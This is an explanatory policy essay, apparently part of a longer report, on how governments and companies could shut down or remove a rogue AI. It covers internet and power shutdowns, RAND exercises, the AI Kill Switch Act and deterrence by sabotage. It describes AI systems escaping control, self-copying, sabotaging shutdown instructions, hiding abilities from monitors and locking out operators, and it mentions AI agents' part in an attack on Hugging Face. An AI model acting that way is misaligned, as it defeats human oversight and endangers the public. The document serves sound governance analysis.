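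Starting to license new AI chips soon would make a large difference. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, so a licensing rule could begin in one place. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued and every new chip needed a licence, today's chips would make up only about 9% of the total after two years. They could still run a dangerous model, but the AI would have far less computing than the people hunting for it.

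### Governments that already cut off the internet

Governments often restrict internet access in their own countries. In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, more than in any earlier year. The count, published by the digital-rights group Access Now, includes regional cuts and blocks on single platforms as well as national blackouts. Conflict was the most common trigger.

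Governments sometimes shut down the internet for minor reasons. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), which uses a separate dataset, attributes 59 shutdowns in 2025 to efforts to prevent cheating in public exams. A government that shuts down the internet for an exam might well do so for a rogue AI.

According to the Internet Society, 83.1% of national internet shutdowns between 2019 and 2025 lasted a day or less, and the longest lasted 102 days. Iran began a nationwide shutdown on 8 January 2026 that had not ended when the organisation reported on it in August, and the authorities used the blackout to hide killings. A country can therefore survive for months without normal internet access, though its people suffer terribly.

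These cases are better evidence of whether governments can give such an order than of whether it would stop an AI. Governments want to stop people from communicating, and can succeed even if the blocks have gaps, but a few gaps could be enough for an AI to send out a copy of itself. In Russia, for example, each internet provider carries out the government's blocks on its own, so what gets through varies from one network to another. Satellite links are another gap, although governments are getting better at closing it. Rosson and Anthonio count 14 cuts to satellite internet in seven countries in 2025, up from four the year before.

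The United States also has little experience of internet shutdowns, although most of the AI computing is there. The Internet Society recorded no shutdowns in North America from 2019 to 2025, and Rosson and Anthonio list only one in the United States in 2025. Cutting the country off from the rest of the world would also leave its data centres running. They would still be connected to each other unless providers cut the links inside the country too.

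### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) covers a much worse situation, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice. The paper examines three options with possible global reach: nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown, and AI tools that fight the rogue AI. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres.

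A nuclear explosion high above the Earth creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics by causing high voltages in wires. For this to help, Vermeer explains, four things would have to be true:

1. The pulse damages the equipment the AI needs.
2. The United States has enough suitable weapons.
3. The attack hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers do not retaliate.

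All four are doubtful. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 of them. A metal-sided building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, which might protect a data centre. Long cables pick up more of the energy, so the pulse could damage the power grid more than the chips. The launches would look to Russia or China just like the start of a nuclear war.

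An internet shutdown sounds milder, but the internet has no central switch. Vermeer considers three ways of turning it off:

| Method | What the United States would need | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the largest networks from telling others how to reach them | Control of nearly all the big backbone companies at once, most of them probably foreign | An AI might find routes through smaller and private networks |
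| Shut down the root servers, the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 operators, 9 of them American and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan | Other computers keep copies that work for about a day, and an AI can use numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect the equipment itself | Access to over 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned submarine cables | Private links and satellites would still carry some traffic |

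The root servers look like the easiest target because few organisations run them, all in the United States or friendly countries. However, people need website names much more than an AI does. Disconnecting the largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer thinks nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to matter.

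The third option is to release other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power it needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other two options but highly speculative. A hunter that people could still control might be too constrained to defeat the rogue AI, as Gruetzemacher also warns, and an unconstrained one could become a second rogue AI. A hunter's owners could, however, give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computing power it could find.

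Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that preventing such a situation is therefore very important. That seems right for the case the paper considers, although Vermeer calls the work preliminary and tests none of the options. But the case is close to the worst imaginable. Several of the objections assume an AI clever enough to rebuild its own routes across the internet, and a cruder one that only copies itself might not manage without website names. Vermeer also assumes that nobody has made plans with other countries beforehand, but thinks such plans could provide better options.

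The paper shows that "we can always turn off the internet" is a poor plan, but it doesn't show that shutdowns in general are hopeless. Where people can identify the AI's location, Vermeer prefers cutting the power to that cluster of data centres or that region.

### What a blackout costs

Turning off the power is the broadest option, and its effects on people are the best documented. In the essay for MIRI, Sabien cites the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, which he says lasted 29 hours, affected some 50 million people and led to as many as 90 deaths. He also writes that the Texas grid went down for over two weeks in 2021 and that about 700 people died.

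The Texas figures need some correction. The state's official count was 246 deaths, and 700 is close to one news organisation's estimate of excess deaths, or deaths above the number normally expected. Such estimates can include deaths that officials miss, but they are less certain. The grid operator's forced power cuts lasted about three days, not two weeks. Freezing weather also made the loss of heating far more dangerous. When nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on a mild day in April 2025, most customers had it back by the next morning, and news reports linked far fewer deaths to the blackout.

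The 2003 blackout caused up to 1.8 deaths per million people affected. Texas had about 29 million people, so its toll was between 8 and 24 per million. As a very rough estimate, these rates would mean between about 600 and 8,000 deaths in a country of 340 million. A deliberate national blackout could easily be worse, because many Texans never lost power, and in 2003 the surrounding regions could send help. It could also last much longer than three days if people were still looking for the AI.

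Whether such a blackout is justified depends on how likely the threat is to be real and how likely the blackout is to stop it. Suppose a blackout would kill 3,000 people and have a 5% chance of stopping an AI that would otherwise kill a million. The blackout would save lives on average only if the chance that the threat is real is above 6%. If shutting down data centres would kill 30 people and have a 50% chance of working, that threshold would be 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000.

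The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two cases is probably realistic. A narrow shutdown that works is worth ordering on a slight suspicion, while ordering a broad one that probably won't work requires strong evidence. By the time anyone has that evidence, the AI may have spread too far for a narrow shutdown to work.

### How backups help

Backup systems reduce the harm a shutdown causes. Hospitals can keep generators and fuel, waterworks can store water, and shops can accept cash. Grid operators can practise running the grid without AI or the internet. If such preparations reduced the deaths in the example from 3,000 to 600, the blackout would be worth ordering if the chance that the threat is real were at least 1.2%, instead of 6%. They would also save lives in ordinary storms and cyberattacks, so a government would have reason to fund them even if it didn't believe in the threat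 of rogue AI.

These backups have to work without whatever people are turning off. A hospital that stores its paper procedures on a cloud service has no backup for an internet shutdown. Barnett and colleagues also want stock markets, power grids and supply chains to have circuit breakers, so that a failure in one part does not spread to the rest. People could then disconnect one region and leave its neighbours running.

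Data centres have backup generators, so if a government cut the power to a whole region, homes would lose power at once while the AI could keep running until the fuel ran out. To stop it sooner, someone would have to go to the building and turn off the generators, and anyone who could do that could also disconnect the building from the grid without cutting off everyone else. Blacking out a region therefore makes sense only if nobody knows which buildings the AI is in. Even then, it would not stop laptops with charged batteries or computers in other countries.

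Turning everything back on would also be dangerous. Gruetzemacher warns that a rogue AI could stay hidden in equipment that people had switched off, and that they would be very tempted to turn that equipment back on. Replacing the computers and network equipment would give almost complete confidence that the AI was gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's existence. A cheaper precaution would be to store enough clean equipment, never connected to any network, to restart a few essential services such as water and emergency calls. The rest could stay off for longer while people checked it.

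## Getting governments and companies to agree on a shutdown

Even a fairly narrow shutdown may need several companies to act at once, because the leading AI developers rent most of their machines. A broader one would need several governments. Sabien accepts that people can physically switch off servers and power grids, but he doubts they could agree to do it.

For a coordinated shutdown to work, three things have to be true:

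1. Someone has the authority to order it, or everyone who has to act agrees to.
2. Enough of these people believe that the threat is real.
3. Nobody who refuses can undo what the others have done.

### Sabien's argument about trust

In the essay for MIRI, Sabien borrows an example from Orson Scott Card's sequels to the science-fiction novel *Ender's Game*. A civilisation spread over a hundred planets can end a threat by taking its main internet servers offline at the same moment and updating every device before it reconnects. Its leaders explain the plan, the public cooperates, and they complete it within a few months. Sabien finds this harder to believe than the books' interstellar travel.

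He then asks what would happen if a small team of researchers today discovered that turning off the internet for three days would avert a disaster. He argues that no authority has the trust of both left and right, and that no group of experts could persuade the leaders of the English-speaking countries, Europe, Russia and China alike. Opponents would call the threat exaggerated, or a pretext for taking away people's freedom. They could defeat the plan without winning the argument, because it would fail if they kept even a few people from taking part. Sabien concludes that a response that must be both large and quick is "realistically impossible".

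This seems right for plans that need everyone's consent, but plans that fewer people have to approve require less trust. Governments often act against the wishes of a large part of the public, and a power company doesn't need a national consensus to disconnect a data centre.

### The tribute to Edison

Sabien gives the example of a proposal to cut off electricity across the United States for two minutes to mark the death of the inventor Thomas Edison in October 1931. By his account, the government briefly considered it, critics objected to the cost and the danger, and President Herbert Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. The tribute didn't require anyone to believe in a threat or other countries to help. Sabien suggests that if Americans couldn't manage even that, they would be unlikely to turn off the internet for days.

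Historical sources support most of this. *The Last Breath of Thomas Edison* (The New Atlantis), quoting a book by Tom McNichol, reports that Edison's admirers proposed the two-minute cut and that businesses complained it would cost tens of millions of dollars in lost production. But Hoover gave a different reason for rejecting it in his *Statement on a National Tribute to Thomas Alva Edison* (1931). He said he had made inquiries and found that a cut would be "a great peril to life", because fire protection, water supply, lifts and hospitals all needed electricity.

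The case is therefore weaker evidence of missing trust than Sabien suggests. Hoover expected that cutting the power would kill people for the sake of a gesture, so he was right to refuse, and distrust seems to have had little influence on his decision. We learn very little from it about what he would have done if leaving the power on had been the greater danger.

What happened next counts slightly against Sabien. American Heritage's *The Greatest Inventor Dies* reports that Hoover made his request on a Tuesday for the following evening, at the same moment in all four time zones, and that households across the country complied. The power company in Provo, Utah, refused to put out the town's lights but suggested that people who wanted to take part switch off their own, according to the newspaper report *Thomas Edison Laid to Rest*. But the tribute worked even if some houses stayed lit, so nobody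 had to rely on anyone else. It would have been much harder to arrange if every household had needed to take part.

The example better supports Sabien's point about dependence. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. Less than 50 years later, Hoover thought that stopping the services that relied on electricity "even for an instant" would kill someone.

### How many parties have to comply

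Suppose each party to a shutdown has a 90% chance of complying, independently of the others. If three parties all have to comply, the chance that they do is 0.9³, or about 73%. With ten parties, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Each of the ten would have to be about 97% reliable to bring the chance back up to 73%. Finding a plan that needs only three of them would probably be easier.

The chance of success is higher still if the plan can work despite a few refusals. If any eight of the ten parties are enough, the chance is 93%, higher than for one party acting alone.

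Real decisions are not independent, however. The same evidence may convince everyone or no one, and governments tend to copy each other, so parties may comply or refuse together. In other cases, one party's compliance gives another a reason to refuse. A company that keeps its AI running while its competitors switch theirs off can take their customers, and a government might see a chance to overtake a rival. Here is how much this could matter if each party still complies 90% of the time:

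| Who has to comply | Chance if decisions are independent | Lowest possible chance | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| All of 3 | 73% | 70% | 90% |
| All of 10 | 35% | 0% | 90% |
| Any 8 of 10 | 93% | 67% | 100% |

A shutdown plan with few essential parties is safer, even if you have no idea how their decisions affect each other. If every party has to comply and each is 90% reliable, the chance of success is highest, at 90%, when they all refuse on the same occasions. It is lowest when no two ever refuse on the same occasion. In that case, a plan that needs ten parties would always fail, while one that needs three would still succeed 70% of the time.

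The 90% figure is invented, and organised opposition of the kind Sabien describes would lower it. If each party had a 60% chance of complying, the chance that all would comply would be 22% for three parties and less than 1% for ten.

For AI, fairly few parties might have to agree. Most of the computing is in the United States and China, so those two governments could shut most of it down. But an escaped AI could run on computers elsewhere, and the shutdown could fail if the countries hosting those computers did not act.

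### A simulated crisis in Washington

Officials within one government may not agree either. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025, each time with a different group of 11 to 14 people. The participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each two-hour run had two turns.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows what their goals are.

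In the first turn, participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted a forceful response to prevent further Chinese moves, for example against Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. Fear of more attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive options.

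This problem differs from the missing trust that Sabien describes, because officials who trusted each other could still blame the wrong attacker and choose a disastrous response. A hostile AI would presumably try to cause that mistake. But participants also found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening defences for critical infrastructure. A narrow shutdown could therefore begin before anyone had established who was responsible.

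The second turn removed all doubt about the cause, which gave participants the shared belief that Sabien thinks is hard to create, but they still had no plan. In every run, participants wanted to shut down equipment that might be infected, but doubted that the government could do this on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to take them offline safely, and they would have needed help from equipment manufacturers, some of them foreign. They also disagreed about what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to help destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck systems the country needed.

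The exercise is limited evidence about how a real government would behave. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former US officials, and 11 of those were in the same run. Nobody played the Chinese government or the companies. The organisers told participants in the second turn that AI was responsible, so we can't tell how long real officials would take to accept it. But the lack of a plan is a more hopeful finding than it may seem, because a government can write one without first persuading everybody that the threat is real.

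### Flights in 2001 and lockdowns in 2020

People have sometimes agreed quickly to stop something they depended on. On 11 September 2001, about an hour after the first hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered all civilian aircraft over the United States to land. Roughly 4,500 planes were in the air, and almost all had landed within about two and a half hours.

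The conditions for a shutdown were close to ideal. Air traffic controllers already told pilots where to fly every day, so nobody had to create a new authority. The attacks were on live television. A pilot who stayed up would have been conspicuous, gained nothing and soon run out of fuel. Airlines could also expect to fly again fairly soon, and some flights resumed two days later.

The lockdowns of 2020 are a better test of Sabien's argument because they cost far more and no world authority ordered them. China sealed off Wuhan on 23 January, and by early April governments had told or asked around half the world's people to stay at home. They used their own emergency and public health powers, and in the United States most of the orders came from state governors. Reports from overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy did much to create a shared belief in the danger. Widespread partisanship, suspicion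 and false information did not prevent the lockdowns. Sabien is therefore wrong if he means that nobody can organise very costly action without a single authority that everyone trusts.

However, holdouts mattered less in 2020 than they would in an AI shutdown. Sweden never ordered its people to stay at home, but Norway could still lock down and restrict travel across the border. Even a lockdown that many people ignored did some good, because each avoided meeting slowed the virus a little. But an AI that survived in one country could copy itself back into the others once they reconnected. An AI could also wait for support for a shutdown to weaken, as support for the lockdowns did. Protests against them had begun in several US states by mid-April.

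Large data centres are few and their owners are known, so switching them off would resemble the grounding of flights in some ways. The main differences are that data centres have no existing equivalent of air traffic control, and that a company or country could gain a lot by keeping its own data centres running.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A US government order has already led one company to take two leading AI models offline. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The department lifted the controls later that month.

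This worked because one government had the legal power and one company obeyed. But export controls are an awkward tool for this, and it is unclear whether they would apply to an AI that a company runs only for itself within its own country. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would create a power specifically for emergencies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face.

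The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to make rules requiring these companies to be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The department would also have to update the definitions every year.

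The department could issue an emergency order after any of these incidents:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from the systems that monitor it or can shut it down.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

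Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so it could range from suspending a few accounts to shutting down the whole system. The company would have to keep a copy of the model for investigators, warn its users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though this would not delay the order, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

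A company could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day for a violation, or up to $20 million a day ($7.3 billion a year) if it defied an order. A company that earned more than that from its AI could in principle pay the penalty and carry on, although the department could also ask the Attorney General to take it to court.

The bill would settle who has authority over the largest American AI companies. Once the Secretary gave an order, nobody would need to get a company's directors or its competitors to agree. Under the bill, the department would also consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it makes the rules, and the option of moving work to a backup system or an older version of the AI.

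The bill has some large gaps, though. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the definitions may not cover the incident that prompted the bill, because the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Companies' most capable models may be the ones they don't release. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, and an AI that doubled its copies every day could turn one copy into more than 32,000 in that time.

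Another problem is that the fourth kind of incident is extremely broad. The bill lists some serious examples, such as disobeying instructions in a context relating to critical infrastructure, but the definition is not limited to them, so an AI that pursued an unintended goal in some trivial matter would seem to qualify. This makes it easier for a government to act before anyone dies, but it could also give a government that is quarrelling with a company a pretext to act against it. Companies could reasonably worry about that after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

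Critics also object to the idea as a whole. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 does specify who would decide, but it is much vaguer on the other two questions. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), call the scenarios behind the bill science fiction. They describe one in which a rogue AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A legal duty to have a switch would not help much in that case unless the switch was out of the AI's reach. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who does take the danger seriously, also told CNN that a kill switch won't work in the long run.

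Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track an AI kill switch bill through the Senate in September, but a single objection stopped it, according to *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (The News International, 2026). The objection came from Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, and *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026) argues that he was right. A fast-tracked bill passes only if none of the 100 senators objects. If each senator independently had a 99% chance of not objecting, the bill would pass only 37% of the time. Its failure therefore reflects the procedure more than the number of senators who supported it.

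Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 30 November. He wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, or he would have to reintroduce it. He would be better placed to do that after becoming chair of the House Democratic caucus in January. But a wider argument about whether federal AI rules should replace state ones could hinder the bill, since Lieu would reject a law that stopped states from going further.

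Even if the bill passes, other countries may not follow. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US* (Hale, 2026) quotes the objection that a country's own switch would not protect it from superintelligence built in America. This is the holdout problem again, but the United States has a much weaker excuse because it has most of the computing power.

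### Agreeing before the emergency

Governments and companies could avoid much of the argument during a crisis by deciding in advance what would trigger a shutdown. When US share prices fall by 7% in a day, trading stops automatically for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020. Gruetzemacher gives this rule as a model for AI circuit breakers, together with the equipment that automatically disconnects parts of a power grid and the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. People still have to agree on the trigger, but they can do so before a crisis, when it is less clear who will lose money from a shutdown.

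Gruetzemacher proposes escalating steps against a hostile AI, starting with closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, then shutting down networks and computing, and finally cutting off power and production. More senior officials would have to authorise each further step, which would stay in force until they had verified that the AI was no longer a threat. Circuit breakers are politically easy to introduce because people already accept similar devices, but preparing for escalation is expensive and needs approval at the national security level.

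Automatic stops also sometimes go off by mistake. One that misfired on average once in 1,000 days, or about every three years, would be tolerable if it paused a data centre for 15 minutes, but not if it blacked out a country. Gruetzemacher therefore generally wants people to decide on the largest shutdowns, although an automatic stop with an extreme threshold might make sense if a disaster had cut off the people in charge. So advance agreement can remove the need for consensus on narrow shutdowns but only reduce it for broad ones, because officials would still have to believe the evidence, even if they already knew who decides and what the next step is.

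Gruetzemacher suggests that governments negotiate protocols in advance for disconnecting infrastructure across borders and shutting down systems in several countries at once. A treaty could specify who can declare an emergency, what evidence they must share, what each country would switch off, and how the others could check. In all four of RAND's runs, participants wanted a private channel to China for this purpose. It would have been especially useful early on, when American officials still suspected a Chinese attack. If only the United States and China had to comply and each did so 90% of the time, a joint shutdown would work about 80% of the time or more.

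In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are sceptical of treaties. They argue that a voluntary halt to AI development once it becomes dangerous would fail because armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking. Without a way to verify compliance, each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret, and so would continue too.

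That is a strong objection to an unverified pause, but it applies less to an emergency shutdown. A government that stops developing AI gives up something it wants, while one that helps stop a rogue AI is protecting itself. The shutdown would also be shorter, and large data centres are hard to hide. But a government might believe it could still control its own AI, or suspect that a rival had invented the emergency. Inspectors from both countries would need to be able to examine the evidence quickly, and to practise doing so before a crisis.

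### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that deterrence could take the place of an agreement. A country racing to build superintelligence threatens all the others, they argue, because it could lose control of the AI or use the AI to dominate them. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. If every country expects sabotage, none has much reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

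The sabotage would start with spying and covert interference, such as corrupting a model while it trains. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations, then to physical attacks, and finally to wider hostilities. To limit the conflict, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

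A shutdown that needs everyone's agreement gets harder with each additional country, whereas deterrence through sabotage needs only one country that is willing and able to act, so additional rivals make it more likely. If each of three rivals independently had a 50% chance of acting against a dangerous project, the chance that at least one would act would be 87.5%. A holdout can't undo the sabotage either, because the holdout is the target.

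Mistakes add up in the same way. If each of the three had a 5% chance of wrongly attacking a harmless project, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 14%. The participants in RAND's exercise would have treated a Chinese cyberattack on American infrastructure as an act of war, so it seems optimistic to expect them to see the sabotage of a major data centre as a limited warning. Sabotage that looks like an ordinary software fault is less likely to start a war, but it can't deter anyone either, because deterrence depends on the other side knowing that you are prepared to act.

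More importantly for infrastructure, the threat influences governments, not AI. It might discourage a country from training a dangerous system, which would be very valuable. But it would do little about an AI that had already escaped, or about a gradual handover in which no single project looked threatening enough to attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues also briefly mention off switches shared by several countries. If each country could stop the others' largest training projects, none would need another's consent in an emergency or have to resort to bombing. Governments might accept this for data centres that only train new models, but they would be very unlikely to accept it for the AI that runs their power grids, because a rival could use the switch to cause a blackout.

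## Whether societies would act in time

Exclusion, control, removal and shutdown all fail if they come too late. The last of the five replies is that people will act in time, which depends on three premises:

1. People can recognise the danger before the point of no return.
2. Enough of them agree to act soon afterwards.
3. Acting is still affordable when they agree.

The delays add up. Suppose people recognise a dangerous dependence 18 months before it becomes irreversible. If they take 12 months to agree on removing the AI, and the removal takes seven months, as it did at the Pentagon, they finish a month too late.

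### One more step

In the essay for MIRI, Sabien argues that people won't agree on when to stop, because no clear line separates today's AI from superintelligence. As long as AI is clearly too weak to threaten humanity, anyone can say it is too soon for a shutdown. Once it might be strong enough, experts will still argue that one more step is surely safe and point to its benefits.

If each new generation of AI had a 2% chance of causing a disaster, those experts would be right 98% of the time when they called the next one safe. Over 20 generations, though, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 33%. People who argue only about the next generation can easily miss the cumulative risk.

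Societies can set a firm rule even when the boundary is blurry. Nothing special happens to a car between 49 and 51 miles an hour, but countries still set speed limits. To do so, they need someone with the authority to pick a number and a way of measuring speed that everyone accepts.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something similar for AI, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). His measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that OpenAI tests this on its own unpublished code. On the company's scale, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at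 about 0.76. Under the proposal, companies would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that each company tests on its own code, so the scores aren't comparable. He also warned that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards models for good results. Such a limit could miss gains in general ability. In his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both score about 0.904, but GPT-4o gets 127 on Anthropic's index of general ability and o1 gets 142.5.

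Senior people at a leading company now say publicly that there should be a line, which is more agreement than Sabien's argument suggests. But they don't yet have a way of measuring it that their competitors accept. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted in October that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree to slow down together.

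### The hospital that can't go back

Sabien's other argument is about what people would lose by removing AI. A hospital starts using AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200. If it later proposes to remove the AI, everyone will see a plan to let 100 patients a week die rather than a return to last year's normal. He concludes that going backwards is "never acceptable", and that each stronger system quickly becomes too important to give up.

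The hospital's reluctance would be reasonable up to a point. Suppose it is considering switching the AI off for four weeks while experts investigate a possible flaw that could kill 10,000 people. The pause would lead to 400 deaths, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance of the disaster was above 4%. Few investigators could establish from early signs that the chance was that high.

However, the hospital may have more than two choices. If it could go back to last year's AI, which saves 190 patients a week, the pause would lead to 40 deaths and the threshold would fall to 0.4%. Going back works only if the older AI doesn't share the flaw and the hospital has kept it ready to run. A grid operator has a similar option if it keeps its old forecasting model or has staff who can still review outage requests themselves.

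"Never" is also too strong. In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, which about two million people were taking, after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Patients had other painkillers, which probably made the decision much easier. Sabien's argument is therefore most convincing for AI that has no substitute, and operators have some influence over whether theirs has one.

### Why clear evidence comes late

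The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem more generally in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Since nobody can foresee all the harms, he advised choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be mistakes, and keeping the old forecasting model is a small example of this.

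Collingridge's dilemma assumes that the harm eventually becomes clear. Eliezer Yudkowsky is more pessimistic in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He cites a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors sat with them and ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm helps mainly by letting everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so that nobody feels foolish for leaving, and he expected no event to do this for AI.

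The reaction to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face partly supports his view. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot" for the world. But a week later, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the break-in implied.

Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that don't work or do harm, while those that wait for strong evidence may leave society unprotected. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". Agreeing on triggers for action in advance, as Gruetzemacher proposes, would ease the dilemma, although a company with a lot to lose could still dispute whether a trigger had been met.

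### A toy model of delay

A simple model shows how the cost of removing an AI can rise faster than the warnings about it. Suppose a society removes an AI from its infrastructure only when the expected loss from keeping it (the perceived risk of a disaster times its size) is greater than the cost of removal. A disaster would cost 100 units. People estimate the risk at 1% in the first year, and their estimate doubles each year. Removal costs 2 units at first and gets more expensive as people rely on the AI more.

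| Year | Perceived risk | Expected loss | Removal cost if it grows 2.5-fold a year | Removal cost if it grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2% | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4% | 4 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8% | 8 | 31.3 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 16% | 16 | 78.1 | 10.1 |

If the removal cost grows 2.5-fold a year, the society never acts, because over four years that cost grows 39-fold while the expected loss grows only 16-fold. If the cost grows 1.5-fold a year, the society acts in the fourth year, when the expected loss is 8 and the removal cost is 6.8. That is too late if removal was possible only through the third year.

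In the slower case, the society would act in the second year instead of the fourth if backups halved the cost of removal in every year, or if people recognised each level of risk a year sooner. Neither change would be enough if costs grew 2.5-fold, because the expected loss would never catch up with them. In that case, slowing the growth of dependence would help more than either change.

The society in the model is short-sighted because each year it compares only that year's risk with that year's cost. If people in the first year could foresee a 16% risk in the fifth, they would have reason to accept the 2-unit cost immediately, even though the risk was still only 1%. They would also have to count the benefits of the AI that they would miss in the meantime, which the model ignores. A good forecast can therefore replace some of the evidence that would otherwise come too late, if enough people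 believe the forecast.

The model also assumes that fear grows smoothly, but in practice it often jumps after an accident. Suppose an accident raises the perceived risk to 20%, making the expected loss 20. If costs grow 2.5-fold a year, the society would act if the accident happened in the third year, when removal costs 12.5. In the fourth year, removal costs 31.3, so the same accident might only start a debate.

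The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly AI is becoming harder to remove from a grid or a bank. An operator could start by recording each year how long its staff can manage with the AI switched off.

### Five earlier warnings

Past dangers show how long action can take after a warning. These lags run from an early, serious warning to a major response:

| Danger | Warning | Response | Lag |
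|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1924: workers making the additive in the US die of lead poisoning | 1973: US regulators order the first reductions | 49 years |
| Asbestos | 1898: British factory inspectors report harm from the dust | 1931: Britain regulates dust in asbestos factories | 33 years |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974: two chemists explain how they could destroy ozone | 1987: countries sign the Montreal Protocol | 13 years |
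| Year-2000 bug | 1971: the programmer Bob Bemer warns about two-digit years in print | 1998: the US president sets up a council to oversee repairs | 27 years |
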